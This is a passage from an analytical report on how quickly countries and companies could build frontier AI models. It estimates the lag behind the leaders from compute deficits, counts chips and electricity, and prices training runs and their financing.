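The cost of reaching the frontier has risen, while the cost of reaching any given level of performance has fallen. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that frontier development becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive every year. The two trends are compatible because leaders use the cheaper methods as well. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute and f improves over time. When f improves, a given performance requires less spending, which they call the access effect, and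 a given amount of spending buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

In one thought experiment, a big developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a constant budget. When efficiency improves enough, the big developer's model gains a new ability. Further gains let the medium-sized company train a model with that ability, and eventually the individual can too. By then the big developer has a better model. Efficiency gains spread each ability without ending the leader's advantage, even though all three have the same methods.

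In practice leaders also increase their budgets faster than others and keep their best methods to themselves, which widens the gap. The gap narrows if performance hits a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and more spending on that task improves accuracy by almost nothing. General-purpose models show no sign of a ceiling yet, and Fable 5.2 scored above the trend of earlier releases. The argument also assumes that actors have only the models they train themselves, which is false when a leader releases its weights or a spy steals them.

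To estimate how far behind a shortage of compute leaves an actor, suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor g each year and a follower has 1/R of it. The leader last had as little as the follower has now L years ago, where g^L = R, so

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

The United States has received roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. With a sevenfold deficit and fivefold annual growth, L = 1.95 / 1.61, or about 1.2 years. Because L depends on the logarithm of the deficit, even large deficits cause modest delays. At the same growth rate, a tenfold deficit causes a delay of 17 months, and a hundredfold deficit causes a delay of 34 months.

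The result is sensitive to g. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At those rates, a sevenfold deficit is a lag of 17 and 21 months respectively. The lag is longer at the slower rate because the leader took longer to pull ahead by that much. L stays constant only if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If the follower's compute stands still, L rises by a year every year.

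The formula estimates how far behind the leader an actor's model would be, given the compute it has. It leaves out the time needed to get the chips or hire the team, which a state starting from nothing has to add.

### Why measured lags are shorter

Followers have done better than the formula implies. Epoch AI and the two government bodies have measured how far followers trail the frontier, using different models and tests.

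| Who measured | What they compared with the closed or American frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, general index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
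| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring at different dates. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Those releases came four to five months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and six to seven months before October.

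The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short, separate tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The institute can't tell whether models stall in the long attacks because they lack hacking skill or because they can't keep track of a long task. The assessment of Kimi K3 did not estimate its lag in months. But K3 got well past where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did on the same network, so its lag there was probably under eight months. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the overall lag was six months, and at least four.

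According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. At fivefold annual growth, the formula gives Z.ai a lag of at least 17 months, about three times the lag the tests show.

The formula overestimates partly because it ignores better algorithms. When the leader last had as little compute as the follower has now, it was also using older methods. If the follower knows today's methods, the calculation should include the annual improvement in algorithms, a:

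L = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

If better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, the value of a is about 2.5. A sevenfold deficit then means a delay of nine months instead of 14 or 15, and a tenfold deficit means 11 instead of 17. This estimate uses a rate from image recognition and assumes that followers learn the leaders' methods quickly. Pilz and colleagues think those methods now spread mostly through leaks, parallel invention and people changing jobs.

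The rest of the difference has several likely causes. Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of serving customers, so the two companies may differ by less than tenfold in what they can devote to building models. Followers can train on the outputs of stronger models. They can also gain a lot from post-training alone, as Z.ai did.

Measured lags also somewhat understate the gap with the leader. They date the leader's progress from public releases, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mowshowitz thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use. UK AISI's tests may instead overstate the gap, since the institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

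More importantly for latency, the table describes the most successful followers. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek had experienced teams and had already trained several large models. A state that has only bought the chips has no such record, so the simple formula is probably a safer guide for it. The formula gives 14 or 15 months for a sevenfold deficit, and even that assumes a competent team.

A month of lag is a larger gap in capability when models are improving faster. The blogger scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software task models can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, a leader six months ahead can complete tasks nearly three times as long as a follower can.

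### With whose permission

SK Telecom's consortium in South Korea already has its American chips, so it could probably train another model as large as its first even if sales stopped, but it could not train one ten times larger. Its latency for the smaller model now depends little on anyone else, while its latency for a frontier model depends on further deliveries.

A conditional estimate of when a country could build frontier AI should name the input it depends on, the supplier and whoever can stop the supplier. One example is "eighteen months, if Nvidia delivers the chips and Washington allows the sale". A government told only "eighteen months" may plan to rely on frontier AI in a crisis that would cut off its chips. It also needs a second estimate for the case where the supplier refuses, which may be a decade or no date at all.

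How fast a refusal takes effect depends on the input. Access to a model over the internet can end at once. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses and governments in allied countries lost Anthropic's best models without warning or contractual remedy after the American licensing order of June 2026. A company that rents computing power is similarly exposed. A state that owns its chips keeps them, but without new deliveries it falls further behind each year as the leaders grow. Nobody can recall a downloaded open-weight model, though its developer can stop publishing new ones.

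So few companies make advanced chips that a strict test of self-sufficiency might exclude even the United States. It makes more sense to ask which suppliers could plausibly refuse in the situation the estimate is for. A government preparing for a rupture with Washington can't count on new American chips, but one preparing for a commercial dispute with a single American developer probably can.

Ward-Jackson and McBride partly have the first kind of crisis in mind, since their example triggers include sudden export restrictions. The computing power in their plan would protect Europe if a foreign company cut off its service, but the plan wouldn't produce replacements when the chips wear out or become outdated. They reject a fully European digital stack, which covers much more than AI models, as unaffordable, citing an estimate that it would cost $300 billion and take ten years.

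## Count the chips and the electricity

Once the target is fixed, an analyst can estimate whether an actor has enough chips to reach it. The analyst converts the chips to a common unit, works out how much computing they could do in a few months, and compares the total with what the target model needs. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to find out how many chips the actor has, how many it could devote to one project, and how long it would take to get more.

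### From a stock of chips to a training run

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. (8-bit operations are fast but low-precision. The H100 can perform only half as many 16-bit operations per second.) By this measure, Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, Nvidia's newer GB200 about 2.5, and Amazon's Trainium2 about two-thirds of one.

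The size of a training run is then

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They fall well short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

A.X K1, the 519-billion-parameter Korean model, is a good test of the formula because SK Telecom published enough detail to check the answer. The team started pre-training on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, went up to 1,536 after several days, and finished after about 73 days, or 6.3 million seconds. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. If the chips ran at 30 per cent of their 8-bit peak, the smaller number would give

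1,024 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 6.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the larger number 5.7 × 10²⁴.

That is about twice the real figure. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a budget of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a measured speed of 302 trillion operations a second per chip. At that speed, 1,536 chips would do 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 73 days, and the true total must be a little lower because the run began with fewer chips. The error is in the utilisation rate. The measured speed is 30 per cent of the H200's 16-bit peak but only 15 per cent of its 8-bit peak, so an analyst who takes the utilisation rate from one source and the peak from another can easily be out by a factor of two.

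Another check needs no knowledge of the hardware. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A.X K1 is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its parameters (here 33 billion) on any one token, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Six times 33 billion times 10 trillion is 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations. This is somewhat low, as expected, because the rule leaves out part of the work.

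The same rule gives only 1.6 × 10²⁴ for the model's successor, A.X K2. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company planned to train it on 512 Nvidia B200s for about 70 days. It had roughly 16 trillion tokens of candidate text but only enough compute to train on about half of them, so it kept the best. A.X K2 beat A.X K1 on every test, by more than 30 percentage points on some. A stock of chips that was too small for a given level of capability in January may therefore be large enough by August.

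Both models are tiny by the leaders' standards. On Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures, the largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 200 times as much as A.X K1. If compute grows fivefold a year, the simple lag formula would put the Korean model more than three years behind. Its test results suggest a smaller gap. It slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3.1, a strong Chinese model from August 2025, in a mathematics competition, but did much worse with long documents (36 against 53 on one test).

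An analyst can also solve the formula for the number of chips a given target requires. The table assumes a 90-day run and SK Telecom's speed of about 300 trillion operations a second per H100e. The power figures include the chips, servers and networking but not cooling. They are based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which gives about 1,450 watts for an installed H100 and about 2,090 for a GB200.

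| Size of run | FLOP | H100e needed | Power, using H100s | Power, using GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8,600 | 12 MW | 7 MW |
| Common regulatory threshold | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 62 MW | 35 MW |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 214,000 | 310 MW | 180 MW |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 million | 3.1 GW | 1.8 GW |

The Grok 4 row looks about right, because xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, had 200,000 chips from February 2025 and Grok 4 came out that July. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, they are now about ten times the size of Grok 4's.

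More time can make up for fewer chips, up to a point. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than two and a half years on 20,000 H100e, and the model would be far behind the frontier when it was finished.

Final training runs took only a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied. If the same share holds for a one-year programme ending in a run the size of Grok 4, the programme would need the equivalent of somewhere between 210,000 and 530,000 H100 chips in constant use.

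### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI has estimated the compute that the five largest American developers use for all purposes, including serving customers.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
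| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Except for SpaceXAI, the ranges are wide because outsiders have to infer the number of chips from other facts. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the power-based estimate. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or an error in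 OpenAI's estimate could explain the gap.

The documentation's estimate for SpaceXAI is 635,000, slightly higher than the table's, with a range that runs up to 787,000. The company has been unusually specific about the chips in Memphis, and the main uncertainty is whether part of a second phase was running by the end of December.

These numbers are nearly a year old, and the companies have grown quickly since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $6.8 billion in cloud spending in all of 2025. The table also covers only American firms, so it leaves out Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

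OpenAI devoted about half its compute to R&D in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100e by the end of the year. That is well above the 210,000 to 530,000 needed for a programme on the scale of Grok 4. For these five companies, the shortage of chips probably affects how far ahead they can get more than whether they can build a frontier model.

### Who has the rest

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by then, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but their AI labs seem to have had only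 about half of that share.

Some of the rest serves smaller model developers and people running open-weight models. Some generates images and video, supports scientific work, or chooses which posts and advertisements people see. Meta's recommendation systems are large AI models trained on thousands of chips, and they support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year.

Firms with large stocks of chips are potential builders of frontier AI, even if they have no leading model now. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of all AI compute. Amazon and Microsoft supply much of what Anthropic and OpenAI use, and could in principle keep more of it for their own models. Owners can also change course quickly. In 2025 Meta started hiring researchers on enormous salaries and promised each of them more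 computing power than any rival offered, and its lab's compute roughly quadrupled in a year.

But chips that a frontier lab doesn't use are rarely idle. Cloud companies have contracts, often for about five years, and Meta would lose advertising revenue if it took chips away from its recommendation systems. The share of chips outside the frontier labs may also shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their combined share would rise from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent in five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and growth at that rate would need far more investment in chips than anyone has planned.

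An actor's latency depends partly on whether it owns its chips, rents them or has them allocated by a parent company. An owner can repurpose its chips at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so they depend on their providers to renew the contracts, though renting is also the quickest way to grow. In May 2026, Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, by signing a contract with SpaceX. Google DeepMind gets the chips Google allocates to it, and Google's managers could change that allocation next quarter.

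One of the most common mistakes is to credit a lab with all of its parent company's chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about 69 per cent of them were running and that DeepMind had 46 per cent of those, which gives the 1.58 million in the table. Using the full 5 million would overstate DeepMind's compute threefold. SpaceX's two Memphis sites had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but only about 1.1 million were available to its own lab after the Anthropic deal. Google was due to rent another 280,000 from October.

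It isn't always clear which category applies. CNAS reports that SK Telecom procured its own chips for A.X K1, but the company's technical report attributes some of its early difficulties to the network in "managed cloud environments" and gives Amazon's as an example. If the consortium was renting from Amazon, then even its ability to build another model of that size depends on an American company.

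### Compute by country

The United States accounts for 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China for about 10 per cent, a sevenfold lead, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records and includes chips made in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large clusters, gives similar shares of about 75 and 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, have only marginal shares.

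The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data as a lower bound because Chinese operators disclose little. Most official counts also omit smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. If one organisation controlled all of that, it could do several training runs the size of Grok 4 at once, but the compute is divided among many companies.

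Large single sites are even more concentrated. In Epoch AI's June 2026 site data, ten data centres had the roughly 215,000 H100e needed for a run of Grok 4's size. Nine are in the United States and one is in Malaysia. The largest Chinese site on the list, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had about 130,000. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, now the world's largest. The list is incomplete, and Chinese sites are more likely to be missing than American ones.

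Some sites serve foreign companies. Microsoft uses the site at Sines in Portugal, for example, and OpenAI will use the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 owns.

Governments usually control much less computing power directly. CNAS lists more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, one of the bigger national projects. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100e, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about three months if the government used the cloud for nothing else. A recent AI extension to the French national supercomputer Adastra has only 112 chips.

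### Electricity

More chips need more power. A fleet like OpenAI's gets roughly 900 H100e from each megawatt of computing equipment, so a million H100e need a little over a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Cooling and other losses add 10 to 70 per cent to that, depending on the building. The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 GW of power in the first half of 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading site in 2030 would need 9 GW if the trend up to 2025 continued.

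Frontier AI's electricity needs are large compared with what a grid can spare in one place, but small compared with what an industrial country generates. AI compute worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the power use of New York State. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs a few hundred megawatts, which most rich countries could supply. Electricity is therefore unlikely to stop a state that wants a 2025-level model. It could stop one that wants to match the current leaders, because several gigawatts on one site would require new power plants, new transmission lines, or both.

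The difficulty is mostly in connecting to the grid. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy said that large new data centres in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them, might wait up to seven years for a connection. Ireland's grid operator said in 2022 that it did not expect to connect more data centres around Dublin before 2028. Developers get around such delays by generating their own power, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines, or by building where power is available. Egan (2025) warned in *Global Compute and National Security* that permitting and energy constraints might slow the United States while countries with capital, spare energy and fewer rules, including the Gulf states, built frontier-scale data centres.

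A year later CNAS (2026) argued that chip production had become a binding constraint on the global buildout, because new factories take years to build. The two views are compatible, since chip output limits how much everyone can install in total, and the availability of power affects where they install it. A latecomer faces both limits, but which one it meets first depends on its circumstances. Portugal or Norway might find the power before the chips, whereas a cloud company with chips on order for Virginia may not have the power to run them there.

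### How long a site takes

The record for the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, from 80,000 H100e to about 760,000 by the end of May 2026. The companies behind these sites build at very different speeds. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 went from no working chips in February 2025 to 280,000 H100e by October. The Portuguese site had none in October 2024 and got its first 32,000 in April 2026, 18 months later. Google's site at Fort Wayne, Indiana, was already on Epoch AI's list in September 2024, and Epoch AI expected its first chips in December 2026. Meta's Hyperion, first listed in December 2024, was due to get its first chips, 3.7 million H100e, at the start of 2028.

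These intervals are rough because they start when observers noticed the site, and companies may already have spent a year or more on land, permits and power. For a state without an experienced builder, 18 months to two years from a decision seems optimistic but possible. Installing the chips takes a few weeks to about six months, though Nvidia's GB200s took longer in early 2025 because the racks overheated.

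If the trend continued, the record would grow about sixfold during an 18-month build. To reach the frontier, a latecomer would have to plan a site several times larger than any that exists and order the chips before it had a team that knew how to use them.

Announcements are a poor substitute for this sort of dating. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If those were GB200s, one year's quota would be about 1.3 million H100e. Nineteen months later the campus was due to have its first 250,000, and Epoch AI's projection doesn't reach 2 million until January 2028. An analyst who entered the announced figure in 2025 would have credited the UAE with compute that it didn't have and that OpenAI is going to use anyway. Even chips a company has already bought may be in a warehouse,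 which accounts for most of the gap between the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and the 12 to 16 million in operation.

### Memory, networks and scattered sites

H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip calculates, but not how much memory it has or how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. The H200 counts the same as the H100 although it has far more memory. Epoch AI's separate index for running models accounts for memory and communication. On that index, the world's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model to generate attempts, so a count in H100-equivalents probably understates what the newest chips can do for post-training.

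SK Telecom's first weeks show how much the network matters. Its initial set-up got only 95 trillion operations a second out of each chip, less than a third of the eventual speed. The engineers then divided the model among the chips differently, so that less traffic crossed the network, and the speed rose to 261 trillion. The rest of the increase came from switching part of the arithmetic to 8-bit precision and one smaller change. The result was still a fifth below plan, so the team added 512 chips. With the original set-up, 1,536 chips would have delivered about 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the same 73 days. A state could own enough chips and still lose two-thirds of their computing power to a bad network or an inexperienced team.

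Whether a model can be trained across several sites depends on how often the sites must exchange data and how fast the connection between them is. A.X K1's weights were updated about every 75 million tokens, or roughly once every 50 seconds. Two sites sharing the work would have to combine their updates each time, with one number for each of 519 billion parameters, or about a terabyte at 16 bits. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, which is fast for a university, that takes 83 seconds, longer than the time between updates. Over 10 terabits a second, the kind of capacity that a cloud company installs between its own data centres, it takes less than one second.

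Large companies can train one model across several data centres. Google did this with Gemini Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI said it did the same with GPT-4.5 in 2025. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with a dedicated network so that they can work on one job. In spring 2026 the two sites together had about 820,000 H100e, slightly more than the largest single site.

Actors without such links can make the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of hundreds, but the copies drift apart between merges, and the merged model may learn less from each token. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on about a trillion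 tokens with up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The six-operations rule gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for that run, about one eight-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A run a hundred times larger would still use only just over 1 per cent of Grok 4's compute.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Remote sites can generate the model's attempts and send them back as text, which is far smaller than a terabyte of weight adjustments, and they need a fresh copy of the weights only occasionally. As developers shift effort from pre-training to post-training, the case for a single enormous site gets weaker.

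A European coalition like the one Ward-Jackson and McBride propose could use ten national clusters of 20,000 H100e each for a run nearly the size of Grok 4's, if the clusters had links like Fairwater's. No country would have to supply 300 megawatts in one place. The members would have to run the same software and agree to use their clusters for nothing else for three months. They would still need 200,000 H100e in total, because spreading a run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it takes.

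## Price the attempt and find who could pay

A training run the size of Grok 4's would use 214,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or about 460 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume that renting an Nvidia H800, which has the same peak speed as an H100, costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices the run would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. By the same calculation, SK Telecom's pre-training of A.X K1 would have cost at most about $8 million. These figures cover only the last step of the work, though people often quote them as the price of a model.

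### What the final run leaves out

To find out what the earlier steps cost, Denain and Wu needed companies that had disclosed their spending on R&D compute. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For a third case, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending.

The two Chinese companies did not report what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated the costs from the models the companies had released. They divided the FLOP used to train each model by the speed a chip achieves in practice, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by the rental price. Companies pay for a model's compute some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the price,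 the chips' utilisation and, where a company had disclosed too little, the size of the run.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

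An analyst who prices only the final run would therefore underestimate the R&D compute bill by a factor of four to ten. For a programme that ends in a run the size of Grok 4's, the bill would be roughly $3 billion to $14 billion. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments, when jobs fail and between jobs.

It is much less clear whether the study shows that catching up is cheap. Only MiniMax's larger share fits the idea that a follower needs fewer experiments, and that result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, the same as Z.ai's. MiniMax's 12 per cent is slightly too low because the R&D total still includes the Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's share may be too high because its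 reported spending covers rented compute but not the hardware it owns.

The share is also a weak test of the idea, because a follower could skip experiments the leader has already done, spend the savings on new ones, and have the same share as the leader. The totals are more suggestive, since OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. But neither company matched OpenAI's models, so some of the difference reflects a lower target. Both had also done well enough to go public, and the sample leaves out companies that spent similar sums and failed. A newcomer should probably budget towards the top of the range, because it has more to learn than an experienced follower.

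Staff and other costs add to the compute bill. In Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending, which I use here without the compute that serves customers, they came to another 66 per cent of R&D compute at Z.ai, 71 per cent at Anthropic and 94 per cent at MiniMax. The Anthropic figures are rough because they come from press reports of the company's projections. The MiniMax figures put R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for the full year, so the two counts probably define it differently. If the percentages hold for a larger programme, the $3 billion to $14 billion rises to roughly $5 billion to $27 billion.

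### The cost of entry and the cost of staying

That sum would buy one attempt at a model of 2025 size, but the leaders now spend more than that every year. According to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate, compared with $433 million in 2023. The $40 billion includes the cost of serving customers. OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on R&D compute in 2026 if R&D takes half of its $50 billion compute spending, as it did in 2025.

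A latecomer would probably pay more for each chip-hour than these companies do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A government in a hurry would be buying in the same short-term market, and few cloud companies could spare 200,000 chips for three months.

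The alternative is to build a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At that rate, a site with enough GB200s for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $7 billion, and one ten times larger about $68 billion. Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning such a site and have to be replaced, so most of what looks like a one-off cost recurs. When Anthropic arranged its own data centres, it leased the chips for five years, while the company supplying the buildings took initial ten-year leases on them.

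Staying at the frontier also gets more expensive each year. At the growth rate that Woodward and Rogoyski give, an entrant that spent $10 billion in its first year would need $20 billion to $35 billion in its second, and $40 billion to $120 billion in its third.

An actor can pay less by accepting a lag. If the leader's budget triples every year, a follower needs a third of it to stay one year behind and a ninth to stay two years behind. Against OpenAI's $25 billion, that is about $8 billion or $3 billion this year, before any savings from better algorithms. But the follower's bill also triples every year. Only an actor with a fixed target, such as Ward-Jackson and McBride's "good enough" model, can expect the cost of entry to be most of the total.

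### Ways of paying

Customers are the best source of money for staying at the frontier. Josh You and Lynette Bye estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, so its customers now cover nearly all of those expenses. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent a little over twice its revenue, MiniMax about six times and Z.ai more than eleven times.

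A company earns revenue only once it has a model worth paying for, so someone other than customers has to fund its entry. For start-ups this is usually shareholders. Global Neighbours, reposting a story by the Chinese magazine Caixin, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Chinese labs have also found investors, though later and on a smaller scale. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (roughly $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to Ifeng's *China's seven big AI firms reach $10.7 billion in annual revenue* (2026), a Chinese news summary of research by the consultancy Rhodium Group. Equity suits a risky attempt because the company doesn't have to repay shareholders if it fails. But equity funding also depends on investors' mood, and they valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue and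 Anthropic at 21 times.

Lenders want to be repaid whatever happens, which until recently would have ruled out most AI developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got round this. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in the United States. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion to separate companies that exist only to own the equipment and buildings.

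The larger deal covers Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and the chip designer Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom agreed because it profits when more TPUs go into use. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the biggest guaranteed portion. Only part of that gap is due to the guarantee, because the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last. In the other deals, project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres, and Google promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant defaults.

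Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. This is persuasive for Anthropic, since investors committed much of the money before its revenue jumped in 2026. It is weak evidence about a newcomer, which would have no large customer base and perhaps no supplier willing to guarantee its debt. A government could guarantee a national firm's debt instead, and would pay only if the firm defaulted. A firm that relies on a foreign supplier's guarantee needs the permission of one more company.

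Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have a simpler arrangement because a profitable parent company pays for them. The parent can act quickly and need not persuade outsiders, but AI spending now strains even the richest parents. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* calculates that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. The five raised $163 billion of net debt in those six months. In China, the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

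Public money matters more in China than in the United States. Rhodium estimates, according to Ifeng, that state funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI this year, and 47 per cent in chips and servers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with a valuation that rests partly on expected state support. Rhodium nevertheless expects state investment to keep favouring chips over frontier labs. It also thinks that shortages of both finance and chips limit what Chinese firms can build.

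### Why revenue is a poor guide to capability

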